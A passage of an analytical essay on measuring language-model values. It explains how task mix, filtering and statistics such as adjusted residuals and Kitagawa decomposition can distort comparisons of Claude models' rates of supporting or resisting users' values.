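The first premise defines a disposition as a set of conditional responses, one for each kind of task. Someone could object that a disposition is a general tendency, best measured by averaging over many situations. For example, we call a person friendly because of how they behave on the whole.

Personality psychologists long worked with this idea of traits, and found that people's behaviour varied surprisingly much between situations. For example, there was typically a low but positive correlation between how conscientious people were in one situation and in another. Many researchers responded by averaging each person's behaviour over many situations. This produces reliable differences between people, but it treats the variation within each person as error.

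Mischel and Shoda argue that part of this variation is a stable feature of the person. They describe it with *if-then profiles*, which state what a person tends to do if a given situation arises. Their main evidence comes from a residential summer camp for children aged 7 to 13, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks. The observers recorded how the children behaved in five situations: when a peer teased or threatened them, when a peer approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised them, warned them or gave them a time-out.

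The researchers compared each child's behaviour in a situation with that of the other children in the same situation. One child was far more verbally aggressive than average when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than average when a peer was friendly. Another was most aggressive when a peer was friendly and not especially aggressive after a warning. To check that such profiles were more than noise, the researchers built two for each child from separate sets of episodes and correlated them. If the variation were only error, the average correlation would be zero. It was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for prosocial talk. All four correlations were statistically significant, but they were well short of perfect stability, and the one for prosocial talk was weak.

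This supports the first premise. A child who reacts badly to teasing and gets teased twice as often next summer will be more aggressive overall without having changed. Mischel and Shoda argue more generally that behaviour changes with the situation, even if the personality behind it stays the same. They still consider averages useful, comparing them to climate figures, which correctly show that San Francisco is cooler and wetter than Los Angeles but are little help in forecasting tomorrow's weather. An average over tasks is similarly useful for comparing models, provided that the models faced the same tasks. But averages can't distinguish the two aggressive children if both children happen to have the same one.

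The camp study also gives a reason to be careful about how tasks are divided up. Earlier studies had often defined situations by place or activity, such as the dining hall or woodworking. The camp researchers instead asked children and staff to describe individual campers, and noted the conditions they mentioned, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The important features were whether the interaction was positive or negative and whether it was with an adult or a peer. A task label like "software development" names an activity, as "woodworking" does, and leaves out features of this kind. Whether a request could harm a third party may predict a model's caution better than its subject does. If so, a disposition defined by subject could look unstable even though the model is responding consistently to something the labels leave out.

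Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2014), in *Whole Trait Theory*, give averages a larger role. They describe a trait as a density distribution of states, where a state is how someone acts, thinks or feels at a given moment. On this view, an extraverted person can be quiet at times but spends more time at the outgoing end of the range. The distribution depends on both the situations the person meets and how they react to them. If we applied this idea to a language model, how often it expresses each value in real use would be part of its trait, and a new task mix could change that trait. The first premise would then be wrong about what a disposition is.

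But Fleeson and Jayawickreme also want traits to have an explanatory part, with mechanisms that make people react differently to different situations. That part could stay the same while the distribution changed. The disagreement over the first premise is therefore partly about which part of a trait should be called a "disposition". For a developer who wants to know whether training changed a model, the reactions are what matter. The distribution also seems to describe a person better than it describes a model. A person's situations come from one life and are partly chosen, so next year's will probably resemble this year's, whereas a model's come from millions of strangers and can change within a week.

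Recent research on people supports separating the situations they encounter from how they interpret them. In *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, Bauditz, Gander and colleagues (2026) call the first "contact" and the second "construal", and describe the mixture of the two in everyday data as a confound. They observed 189 people in online group discussions that followed a fixed procedure, and collected reports from another 1,596 people in daily life. In both studies, people's momentary personality states were associated with how they perceived the situation, which suggests that construal matters a great deal even when contact is nearly constant. But in daily life, some of these associations grew, shrank or reversed depending on who people were with, where they were and what they were doing. This is a reason to report a model's rates within each task as well as an average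 over a reference mix of tasks.

A stable average can arise without a general tendency inside the model. In a computer simulation, Mischel and Shoda created 100 artificial people whose reactions depended only on features of the situation and on how strongly their internal units were connected. Some of these people showed more of a behaviour than others on average over 15 situations, although none had a unit for a general tendency towards it. Huang and colleagues found that a few values, such as helpfulness and transparency, were relatively stable across tasks, and suggest that these may guide Claude much as general values are thought to guide people. The simulation is a reason for caution about that suggestion, but it doesn't show whether Claude has such a general tendency.

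Direct evidence would have to come from inside a model. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) found internal features in a small DeepSeek model that they could strengthen or weaken to shift its answers towards or away from a personality trait across many situations. This makes it more plausible that language models have general tendencies, but it doesn't show that those features cause the differences we see in ordinary conversations, where nobody is adjusting them. Prevalence figures can't show that either.

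## How much values vary by task and tasks vary by sample

A mix effect can occur only if a value's rate differs between tasks and the samples contain different shares of those tasks. Published data on Claude and ChatGPT suggest that both conditions often hold. But some of the best-known figures on how values vary by task are harder to interpret than they seem, because they also depend on the mix of tasks.

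### Values that go with particular tasks

Huang and colleagues looked for values that Claude expressed more often on particular tasks than their overall frequency would predict. "Healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" stood out when users asked for relationship advice, "historical accuracy" when they asked about controversial historical events, and "human agency" when they discussed the ethics of technology. Some links were to tasks as specific as writing marketing copy for the beauty industry, where Claude disproportionately expressed "expertise", "safety first" and "ethical marketing".

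Part of this dependence probably comes from the labels. The labeller chose its own names for values, so it could write "historical accuracy" for a conversation about a disputed war and "accuracy" for one about a tax form, even if Claude took the same care over facts in both. Merging the two labels would make accuracy look less dependent on the task.

The clearest within-task figures concern how Claude responded to users' values. It strongly resisted the user in 9.4% of creative writing conversations but in only 0.7% of those about software development (the seven response categories add up to 100% within each task). Strong resistance made up 3.0% of the whole sample. If a tenth of all conversations had shifted from software development to creative writing, and both rates had stayed the same, that figure would have been about 3.9%, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the model had become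 stricter.

The order of Claude's two most common values also differs between these tasks. In software development, helpfulness comes first at 9.0% and professionalism isn't in the top five, so it is at most 5.7%. In creative writing, professionalism leads helpfulness by 4.5% to 3.9%. These percentages are probably shares of value mentions. If so, at about four mentions per conversation, helpfulness would lead by at least 13 percentage points as a share of software conversations and trail by about 2.4 points in creative writing. Its lead across all conversations is only half a point, so moving a little over 3% of them from software to creative writing would erase that lead.

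### What the coefficients of variation measure

Huang and colleagues also measured how much each value varies between tasks, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The coefficient was lowest for transparency (1.23), helpfulness (1.30) and thoroughness (1.42). These figures are the main basis for the claim that a few values are stable across tasks and may guide Claude in general.

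The paper doesn't make clear whether the coefficients describe counts (how many conversations on each task contain the value) or within-task rates. It also doesn't say whether they cover the 30 broadest tasks, the 458 narrower ones or the 6,745 narrowest.

Counts and rates can give different rankings of how stable values are across tasks. The first invented sample had 7,000 technical conversations, 2,500 about personal advice and 500 borderline requests. The model expressed politeness in 15% of each kind, so the coefficient of variation for its rates is zero. But the counts for politeness are 1,050, 375 and 75, which have a coefficient of 0.82. The counts for harm prevention are 70, 375 and 350, which have a coefficient of only 0.52. If we used counts, harm prevention would look more stable than politeness, even though its rate ranges from 1% to 70%.

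A coefficient based on counts also changes with the mix. In the second invented sample, where the three tasks make up 20%, 40% and 40%, the coefficient for politeness falls from 0.82 to 0.28.

The published figures suggest that the coefficients of variation were calculated from counts, not rates. Huang and colleagues also report a coefficient of 5.43 for helpfulness across the values that users expressed. For rates with an average of m, the coefficient can't exceed √((1 − m)/m), which it reaches only if every rate is either 0% or 100%. A coefficient of 5.43 therefore requires an average rate of at most 3.3%. But the published frequencies of pairs of values imply that Claude expressed helpfulness in about 20% of conversations where the user expressed efficiency, 20% where the user expressed clarity and 13% where the user expressed authenticity. If the average were below 3.3%, Claude would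 almost never have expressed helpfulness alongside most other user values, which is hard to believe. Counts could easily vary this much, because a few user values are far more common than the rest. The coefficients across tasks were probably calculated the same way.

Rates would have caused a different problem, because the narrowest tasks average only about 46 conversations each, and chance alone makes the rates of rare values vary a lot in samples that small. Suppose Claude expressed a value in 0.04% of conversations on every task. Most tasks would have no examples, a few would have one, and the coefficient would be about 7. For a value as common as helpfulness, chance would add only about 0.27. Chance would then partly explain the finding that the most common values are also the most stable. This problem would be much smaller with the 30 broadest tasks.

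The coefficients are weak evidence that Claude expresses helpfulness or transparency at a steady rate. A table of the rates within each of the 30 broad tasks would be much better evidence.

### What an adjusted residual measures

To measure the links between values and tasks, Huang and colleagues used adjusted Pearson residuals, which compare how often a value and a task occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. For one value and one task, the residual is:

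r = (O − E) / √(E(1 − p_row)(1 − p_col))

O is the number of observations with both the value and the task. p_row is the value's share of all observations, and p_col is the task's share. E is the number we would expect if the value were equally common on every task, which is the total number of observations multiplied by both shares. The numerator is therefore the surplus over E, and the denominator is roughly how much that surplus would vary by chance if the value and task were unrelated.

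With 3,307 values, some would appear much more often than expected in a task just by luck. The researchers therefore counted a residual as significant only above 4.33, which keeps the chance of any false positive for a given task at about 5%. The residual for "historical accuracy" on controversial historical events is 24.55, so luck isn't a plausible explanation for that link.

The size of a residual, however, depends on the task mix. Suppose a sample has 100,000 conversations, and the model expresses a value in 10% of those on one task and 2% of all others. If the task makes up 1% of the sample, the value appears in 100 of its 1,000 conversations and 1,980 of the other 99,000, for an overall prevalence of 2.08%. At that rate, we would expect 20.8 conversations on the task to contain the value, so the surplus is 79.2. Dividing the surplus by √(20.8 × 0.9792 × 0.99), or about 4.49, gives a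 residual of 17.6.

If the task's share rises to 4% and neither rate changes, the residual rises to 32.9. The table continues the calculation for larger shares.

| Task's share of conversations | Observed with the value | Expected with the value | Adjusted residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 20.8 | 17.6 |
| 4% | 400 | 92.8 | 32.9 |
| 32% | 3,200 | 1,459.2 | 56.6 |
| 90% | 9,000 | 8,280 | 26.3 |

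The residual peaks when the task makes up about a third of the sample, then falls. We can see why by rewriting the formula in terms of the rates:

r = √N × (a − b) × √(q(1 − q) / (p(1 − p)))

N is the number of conversations, a is the value's rate on the task, b is its average rate on all other tasks, q is the task's share of conversations and p is the value's overall prevalence. Only a − b measures how differently the model responds to the task than to the others. The residual also grows with the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the number of conversations while keeping the same rates and shares would double it.

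Huang and colleagues argue that residuals allow meaningful comparisons between pairs with different baseline frequencies. For example, they say "historical accuracy" has a stronger association with controversial history (24.55) than "creative collaboration" has with writing science fiction (20.73). But the history residual could be larger simply because more people asked about history, so it doesn't show that historical accuracy depends more on its task. In the invented sample, a value with a rate of 6% on its task and 2% elsewhere would have a residual of 18.8 if the task made up 5% of conversations. The value with rates of 10% and 2% has a lower residual, 17.6, because its task makes up only 1% of conversations.

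Even the sign of a residual can depend on what other users ask. In the earlier example with three tasks, the model expresses harm prevention in 15% of advice conversations. The overall prevalence of harm prevention in the first sample is 7.95%, so it is unusually common in advice, and the residual is about 15 for 10,000 conversations. In the second sample, borderline requests raise the overall prevalence to 34.2%, and the residual for advice becomes about −33. An analyst would report that the model emphasises harm prevention when giving advice in the first sample and avoids it in the second, even though its advice was the same in both.

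The test behind the residuals in the Claude data treats observations as independent, but the average conversation has four value labels. If each label counts as an observation, labels from the same conversation aren't independent, so the threshold of 4.33 is only approximate. This hardly matters for a residual of 24.55, but it could matter for residuals just above the threshold.

The researchers preferred residuals to raw percentages, which ignore baseline frequencies, and to odds ratios, which are unstable when data are sparse. Reporting two percentages, such as 10% on the task and 2% elsewhere, would supply the baseline. Data are sparse for rare tasks, but a margin of error around each percentage would show this more clearly than a residual, which combines the size of a difference with the number of people who brought the task.

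### How much the task mix differs in practice

The best data on task shares come from the companies that run the assistants. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of use. According to a United Nations University summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, practical guidance, which includes how-to advice and tutoring, had a share of about 29%, while writing fell from 36% to 24% and seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. Computer programming accounted for only 4.2%.

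OpenAI has since published monthly figures for accounts that individuals manage in *Signals individual data* (2026). In September 2026, practical guidance made up 28.1% of messages, writing 21.4% and seeking information 20.2%, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026). Writing had made up 34.1% in July 2024. If ChatGPT expressed a value in 40% of messages about writing and never elsewhere, this change alone would have cut the value's prevalence from 13.6% to 8.6%.

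The purpose of the messages changed even more, with work-related requests falling from 51.6% to 32.2%, as Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*. The mix also varies by country. Multimedia requests, such as those for images, made up 7.8% of messages worldwide but more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

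Claude's users bring far more programming tasks. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported that, in data Anthropic published in February 2025, 37.2% of queries to Claude were for tasks from computer and mathematical occupations and 10.3% were for arts, design, sports, entertainment and media. In February 2026, computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai, according to the March edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (2026), a series of studies of how people use Claude.

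Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes some of the fall in coursework to winter breaks and notes that new sign-ups brought in more casual users, neither of which affects how Claude responds to a given request.

Anthropic also studies traffic through its API, the interface that developers use to build Claude into their own software. In an earlier edition, Anthropic found that this traffic contained more coding and office work than Claude.ai did. Since August 2025, the share of computer and mathematical tasks has risen by 14% in the API and fallen by 18% on Claude.ai, apparently in relative terms. This is partly because programmers have moved to Claude Code, a coding tool that accounts for much of the API traffic. A value that Claude mostly expresses while coding could therefore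 become rarer on Claude.ai even if programmers used Claude as much as before and got the same kinds of replies.

The mix also changes within a week. In the June edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, in chat and in Cowork, a product for longer tasks. At weekends, users asked for less business correspondence and more emotional support and medical information. If Claude expressed empathy in 30% of personal conversations and 10% of others, empathy would appear in 17% of conversations on weekdays and almost 20% at weekends. Conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. The main values sample covered a whole week, which evens out the weekend effect but not seasonal effects such as the tax deadline.

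Anthropic has directly measured how the mix of outputs affects how much Claude decides on its own. On a scale from 1 to 5, Claude had 0.37 points more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two-thirds of the gap came from users delegating more on the same kinds of output, and the rest came from the different mix of outputs. Autonomy isn't a value in the sense used here, but the result shows that the mix can account for a sizeable part of a difference between products.

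### Why the published shares are hard to compare

It would be useful to know how often Claude would express each value if it had ChatGPT's users. The published categories don't let us calculate this from ChatGPT's task shares, as the table shows.

| Product and period | Unit | How tasks are grouped | Largest published shares | Closest category to coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT individual accounts, September 2026 | Messages | Topic | Practical guidance 28.1%, writing 21.4%, seeking information 20.2% | "Coding help", 4.6% |
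| Claude.ai, February 2026 | Conversations | Occupation that usually does the task | Computer and mathematical 35% | Computer and mathematical, 35% |
| Claude chat and Cowork, spring 2026 | Conversations | Main output | Explanations 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11% | Code and technical work, about 17% |

The 4.6% for ChatGPT comes from *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) and may cover technical help more broadly. The gap with Claude.ai's 35% is so large that differences between their users probably explain much of it, but not all. The ChatGPT data exclude business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresent technical use.

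The last two rows differ by a factor of two, although both describe Claude. The later date and the inclusion of Cowork may explain some of the difference, but the categories matter too. If a programmer asks why a query is slow and gets a written answer, the task belongs to a computer occupation but the output is an explanation. Someone who compared the two figures without checking the definitions might wrongly conclude that half of Claude's programmers had stopped using it.

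Different classification systems can also use similar names for different categories. In September 2026, "seeking information" made up 15.2% of work-related ChatGPT messages worldwide. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) describes a separate system that sorts work messages into 165 activities, including "getting information". That activity made up 9.9% of US work messages in the third quarter, according to Search Engine Journal. Because the two percentages come from different systems, the gap between them isn't evidence that Americans look up less information at work.

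The mix of tasks also depends on the unit counted. If one user asks for a recipe in a single message and another spends 19 messages revising a cover letter, writing makes up half of the conversations but 95% of the messages. Claude Code splits a coding job into many smaller API calls that count as separate tasks, which gives coding more weight than if each job counted once.

The same classifier prompts can produce different shares for the same product and month. The Signals data use the same prompts as Chatterji and colleagues' study, but seeking information made up 18.3% of messages in June 2025 in Signals and 24% in the study. The study took one message from each sampled conversation, while Signals samples messages directly, so the study gives short conversations more weight. This could explain its higher figure if people looking something up tend to have short conversations. But the study's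 figure for July 2024 was lower than Signals' (14% against 16.7%), so this can't be the whole explanation unless the length of these conversations also changed. Search Engine Journal found no stated reason for the difference.

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, both from 2024, are large public collections of real conversations. A researcher could label the same conversations by topic, occupation and output to see how much the task shares depend on the categories used. Neither collection is a good guide to what people ask today, because ChatGPT's mix of tasks has changed a lot since July 2024.

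### How a filter changes the mix

Researchers also change the task mix when they choose which conversations to analyse. The filter in the 2025 Claude study kept only subjective conversations, so it removed far more arithmetic and debugging than career advice.

Suppose a similar filter keeps 20% of technical conversations, 90% of those about advice and 80% of borderline requests. Applied to the first invented sample, it keeps 1,400 technical conversations, 2,250 about advice and 400 borderline requests. Technical help falls from 70% of the sample to 34.6%, advice rises from 25% to 55.6%, and borderline requests rise from 5% to 9.9%. If within-task rates are the same in the filtered sample, the prevalence of harm prevention almost doubles, from 7.95% to 15.6%, and helpfulness falls from 33.25% to 25.4%, even though the users and the model have not changed.

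In practice the filter would change the rates too. A technical conversation that calls for judgment, such as one about how to design an application, probably gives Claude more occasion to express values than a request to check a line of code. We therefore can't undo the filter's effect just by restoring the original task shares.

The filter kept 44.0% of the main sample, from late February 2025, and 42.8% of a second sample of 1.5 million conversations that Huang and colleagues took shortly afterwards. These similar shares suggest that the balance between subjective and objective requests was fairly steady from one week to the next, although the tasks within each group could still have changed.

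Since the removed conversations have no value labels, the overall prevalence of helpfulness could be anywhere from 10.3% to 66.3%. The range is just as wide for every other value, however common or rare it was among the subjective conversations. We can narrow it only by assuming something about the removed conversations. If helpfulness appeared in 10% to 40% of them, for example, its overall prevalence would be between 15.9% and 32.7%.

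The order of the values is just as uncertain. Accuracy appeared in only 5.3% of subjective conversations, 18.1 points below helpfulness. But the filter removed questions with verifiable answers, where accuracy matters most. If accuracy led helpfulness by more than about 14 points in the removed conversations, it would be the more common of the two across all of Claude's traffic. A lead that large seems plausible for questions about visa rules or compound interest.

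Labelling a random sample of the removed conversations would resolve most of this uncertainty. With a sample of 1,000, the 95% margin of error on each rate would be at most about 3 points, enough to estimate the overall prevalence of helpfulness to within about 2 points.

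## Comparing two models whose users bring different tasks

Huang and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus in early 2025. Anthropic has since replaced all three, but the comparison is still useful because the paper gives some rates within tasks as well as totals. For strong resistance, the totals and the within-task rates support opposite conclusions.

### More resistance overall, less on both tasks

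The samples for 3.7 Sonnet and Opus come from the same week, 27 February to 6 March 2025, just after the release of 3.7 Sonnet. The 3.7 Sonnet sample had 700,000 conversations and the Opus sample had 14,841. The filter for subjective conversations kept 43.1% of the 3.7 Sonnet sample (301,753) and 62.1% of the Opus sample (9,218). For 3.5 Sonnet, the researchers used their main sample from the week before.

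Academic papers made up 17.2% of Opus users' tasks, and creative writing made up 15.3%. Opus users also expressed values more often than Sonnet users did, which Huang and colleagues attribute to their heavier use of Opus for value-laden content. The paper doesn't give the same task shares for the Sonnet models, but it compares all three models on creative writing and software development.

| Label and conversations | 3.5 Sonnet | 3.7 Sonnet | 3 Opus |
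|---|---|---|---|
| Strong resistance, all subjective | 3.0% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Strong resistance, creative writing | 9.4%* | 10.5% | 7.9% |
| Strong resistance, software development | 0.7%* | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Strong support, all subjective | 27.8% | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| Strong support, creative writing | 40.2%* | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| Strong support, software development | 12.5%* | 15.6% | 10.2% |
| No user values, all subjective | 35.7% | 37.2% | 19.1% |
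| No user values, creative writing | 12.1%* | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| No user values, software development | 70.3%* | 65.4% | 63.4% |

*These figures cover the whole main sample, which was 91% Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Overall, Opus strongly resisted users about three times as often as 3.5 Sonnet and more than four times as often as 3.7 Sonnet. In creative writing, though, it did so less often than either of them, and in software development it apparently never did. Mild resistance, where the model only hints at other values, follows the same pattern. In creative writing, Opus resisted mildly or strongly in 12.3% of conversations, compared with 17.0% in the main sample and 20.4% for 3.7 Sonnet.

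If the 15.3% share applies to the 9,218 subjective conversations, Opus had about 1,410 conversations about creative writing, and the 95% margin of error on its 7.9% is about 1.4 points. The figure for 3.7 Sonnet is well outside that margin, but the main sample's 9.4% is only just outside it, so the difference between Opus and the main sample is less certain.

The software figures are weaker evidence. The paper doesn't report how many Opus conversations were about software. If they were 3% of the sample, there were about 277, and a model that strongly resisted in 0.7% of them would have done so about twice. With so few expected cases, a count of zero could easily result from chance or from the privacy system, which drops the rarest labels.

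The main sample also represents 3.5 Sonnet imperfectly because it includes some conversations with Claude 3.5 Haiku and with Opus itself, but this probably matters little. If 9% of the sample's creative writing conversations were with other models, those models would have had to strongly resist users about 25% of the time for 3.5 Sonnet's own rate to be as low as 7.9%.

### Simpson's paradox

A pattern that holds within every group can reverse when the groups are combined. This is called Simpson's paradox, after the statistician Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. One example is the two populations with different age structures, where one had lower death rates at every age but a higher death rate overall.

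*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) uses the paradox to test how language models reason. In one question, a university department has a lower overall admission rate than another, but a higher rate among both science and humanities applicants. The model has to say whether the first department is less fair. It should reject that conclusion, because the two departments may attract different mixes of applicants.

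To see how this could happen with Claude, suppose users only bring creative writing and software tasks. Opus has its published resistance rates of 7.9% and 0.0%, and "Sonnet" has the main sample's 9.4% and 0.7%. The task mixes are invented: 80% creative writing and 20% software for Opus, and the reverse for Sonnet. The overall rates are then:

Opus: 0.80 × 7.9% + 0.20 × 0.0% = 6.32%

Sonnet: 0.20 × 9.4% + 0.80 × 0.7% = 2.44%

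Opus resists less than the other model on both tasks, but its overall resistance rate is 3.88 points higher because most of its users bring the task on which both models resist more.

This can happen only if the two models' ranges of within-task rates overlap. If Opus's highest rate were below Sonnet's lowest (0.7%), no task mix could give Opus the higher overall rate. The mixes must also differ enough. With creative writing at 20% of Sonnet's conversations, Opus has the higher overall rate only if creative writing makes up more than about 31% of its own (2.44/7.9).

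The published data aren't enough to establish Simpson's paradox for the real models, because Opus would have to resist less than Sonnet on every task, and we know its rates on only two. Its overall rate of 9.5% is higher than both, so it must have resisted more than 9.5% of the time on some of its other tasks. It could still have resisted less than Sonnet on each of those.

Researchers also use the term "Simpson's paradox" more loosely. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether reducing a language model's bias on one attribute makes it worse on others. An analysis that ignored context found no such effect, but one that accounted for context found that the model had become significantly worse in ambiguous situations involving physical appearance, sexual orientation or disability. The paper uses the term for this result, although the effect disappeared in the combined data rather than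 reversing.

Rankings of models by user preference also depend on the mix of prompts. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) analysed a leaderboard dataset that included eight Claude models. None ranked in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for one category of prompts. According to the paper, complex coding tasks are a small part of the dataset, so doing well on them has little effect on a model's overall rank.

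### Kitagawa's decomposition

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide the difference between two rates into a part due to composition and a part due to the rates within each group. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) describes her method as an extension of earlier standardization methods such as age adjustment. The composition part is the mix effect, and the part due to different within-task rates is the *rate effect*.

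For each task, let p be its share of a model's conversations and r the model's rate of strong resistance on it. The subscript O stands for Opus and S for Sonnet. Then:

Overall gap = Σ (p_O − p_S) × (r_O + r_S)/2 + Σ (r_O − r_S) × (p_O + p_S)/2

The first sum, the mix effect, multiplies each difference in task share by the average of the two models' rates. The second sum, the rate effect, multiplies each difference in rates by the average of the two shares. The two effects always add up to the whole gap, because when we multiply out the brackets, the cross terms cancel and leave p_O × r_O − p_S × r_S for each task, which is that task's contribution to the gap.

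| | Creative writing | Software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus share minus Sonnet share | +60 points | −60 points | |
| Average of the two rates | 8.65% | 0.35% | |
| Mix effect | +5.19 | −0.21 | **+4.98** |
| Opus rate minus Sonnet rate | −1.5 points | −0.7 points | |
| Average of the two shares | 50% | 50% | |
| Rate effect | −0.75 | −0.35 | **−1.10** |

In this example the mix effect is 4.98 points and the rate effect is −1.10, which add up to the gap of 3.88. The mix effect is larger than the gap, so it makes no sense to express it as a percentage of the gap explained. The rate effect means that if both models faced the average mix, half creative writing and half software, Opus's overall rate would be 1.10 points below Sonnet's.

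Instead of averaging, we could calculate the mix effect with Sonnet's rates and the rate effect with Opus's task mix, which gives +5.22 and −1.34. With Opus's rates and Sonnet's mix, the two effects are +4.74 and −0.86. In all three versions, the mix effect is positive, the rate effect is negative, and they add up to 3.88.

Kitagawa also proposed a three-part version. With Sonnet as the baseline, the mix effect is 5.22 and the rate effect is −0.86. The remaining −0.48 is an interaction, which arises because the gap between the models' rates varies across the tasks whose shares differ. The averaged version splits the interaction equally between the other two effects, which is convenient when neither model is a natural baseline. When a developer replaces an old model with a new one, the old model is a natural baseline, so the three-part version may be more informative.

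A task can strongly predict resistance without explaining any of the gap between two models. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* uses poverty as an example. Race may help predict whether a person is poor, but it can't explain much of the change in the poverty rate between two years if the population's racial composition barely changes. Similarly, if creative writing made up half of each model's conversations, the mix effect would be zero, even though both models resist far more in creative writing than in software.

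### Do the tendencies persist after controlling for task?

Huang and colleagues describe Opus as more "values-laden" than the Sonnet models, meaning that Opus and its users both express more values, and that Opus supports and resists users more often. They write that these tendencies "still persist" after controlling for task. The version published at the COLM conference in 2025 makes the same claim with the same figures.

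The claim that Opus was more inclined to resist is wrong for strong resistance on the two matched tasks. The order of the two models reverses on both tasks, although small numbers make the reversal in software uncertain. At best, the two tasks provide no evidence for the claim.

For strong support, the claim holds in creative writing, where Opus's rate is 18.5 points higher than the main sample's and 21.5 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet's. These gaps are far too large to be sampling error. But in software development, Opus is 2.3 points below the main sample and 5.4 points below 3.7 Sonnet. Whether Opus is more supportive on the same tasks therefore depends on how much weight each task gets. If a shared mix contained only these two tasks, Opus would be more supportive than the main sample if creative writing made up more than about 11% of the mix, and more supportive than 3.7 Sonnet if it made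 up more than about 20%.

With the invented mixes of 80/20 for Opus and 20/80 for Sonnet, strong support would be 49.0% for Opus and 18.0% for Sonnet. The mix effect would account for 22.9 points of the 31.0-point gap, and the rate effect for the other 8.1. A developer who compared the totals would correctly conclude that Opus was more supportive on an even mix of the two tasks, but would greatly overestimate the difference.

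The share of conversations in which users expressed no values is 18.1 percentage points lower for Opus than for 3.7 Sonnet across all tasks, but only 2.5 points lower in creative writing and 2.0 in software. This suggests that much of the overall difference comes from the task mix. The difference also mainly describes the users rather than the models.

A model can only support or resist values that users express, so it helps to look only at conversations where they expressed some. Opus strongly supported the user in 54.1% of these, compared with 43.2% for 3.5 Sonnet and 45.2% for 3.7 Sonnet. Its lead over 3.5 Sonnet falls from 16.0 points to 10.9. Opus also still strongly resisted more often, in 11.7% of these conversations, compared with 4.7% for 3.5 Sonnet and 3.3% for 3.7 Sonnet, so how often users expressed values explains little of the gap in strong resistance.

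### Where the extra resistance must come from

The two matched tasks, creative writing and software, account for about 1.2 percentage points of Opus's 9.5% overall resistance rate. All of that comes from creative writing, which made up 15.3% of Opus's conversations and had a resistance rate of 7.9%. The remaining 8.3 points must come from other tasks.

Those other tasks made up at most 84.7% of the conversations, so Opus's average rate on them was at least 8.3/0.847, or about 9.8%. The average would be higher if software had a large share, but software made up at most 15.3%, because creative writing was the second most common task. The average on the remaining tasks was therefore at most about 12%.

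The same arithmetic shows that the matched tasks can explain little of the gap between the models. Opus's overall rate is 7.4 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet's. Creative writing could account for only 1.2 of those points even if it had contributed nothing to Sonnet's total, and software can't have widened the gap. At least 6.2 points therefore come from tasks for which the paper gives no comparison. The gap with 3.5 Sonnet is 6.5 points, and at least 5.3 of them come from such tasks.

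Very different explanations fit these numbers. Huang and colleagues found that strong resistance typically occurs when users ask for things likely to violate Anthropic's usage policy, such as hacking techniques or explicit content. Suppose all three models strongly resist 80% of such requests. If these made up about 10.4% of Opus's conversations, they would account for the whole 8.3 points. They could make up at most 2.6% of 3.7 Sonnet's conversations, because a larger share would push its overall rate above 2.1%. Opus's users would then have made such requests about four times as often, and the gap would be a mix effect.

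Suppose instead that Opus strongly resisted about 48% of requests for academic papers, perhaps because many of them looked like cheating, and never resisted on the other unmatched tasks. This would also account for the 8.3 points. If the Sonnet models rarely resisted such requests, most of the gap would be a rate effect. This explanation seems less likely to me than a difference in how many prohibited requests the models received, but the published figures don't rule it out, and both could contribute.

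### Matching tasks by the names of clusters

The comparison also assumes that "creative writing" covers the same requests for each model. The clustering procedure grouped tasks separately in each sample, and the researchers then matched groups whose names seemed equivalent, though such groups could still contain different requests. They matched "Generate structured creative fiction across diverse literary genres" in the main sample with "Assist with creative writing and storytelling across diverse fictional genres" in the Opus sample.

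A small difference in the share of explicit fiction could produce the whole reversal in creative writing. Suppose every model strongly resists 5% of requests for ordinary fiction and 60% of requests for explicit fiction. If explicit fiction makes up 8% of the main sample's creative writing group, the group's strong resistance rate is 9.4%. If it makes up only 5.3% of the Opus group, the rate there is 7.9%. The 1.5-point difference would come entirely from the mix of requests.

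This could happen even if Opus users asked for more explicit fiction. With enough such requests, the clustering procedure might have put most of them in a separate group. Opus would then have a lower rate in creative writing and a higher one elsewhere, which matches the published figures.

Kitagawa's method can't detect this, because it counts any difference within a task as a rate effect. In this example, dividing creative writing into ordinary and explicit fiction would turn creative writing's part of the rate effect into a mix effect. A rate effect therefore shows a difference between models only if the requests within each task are alike.

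This comparison matched only two tasks, while the main sample had 30 at the top level. A better comparison would sort the conversations from all three samples into one common set of tasks, then compare the models on every task with enough conversations.

### What the privacy limit rules out

By default, Anthropic's privacy system crosses at most two attributes, so researchers can count how often each response type occurs on each task but can't also break those counts down by the values users expressed.

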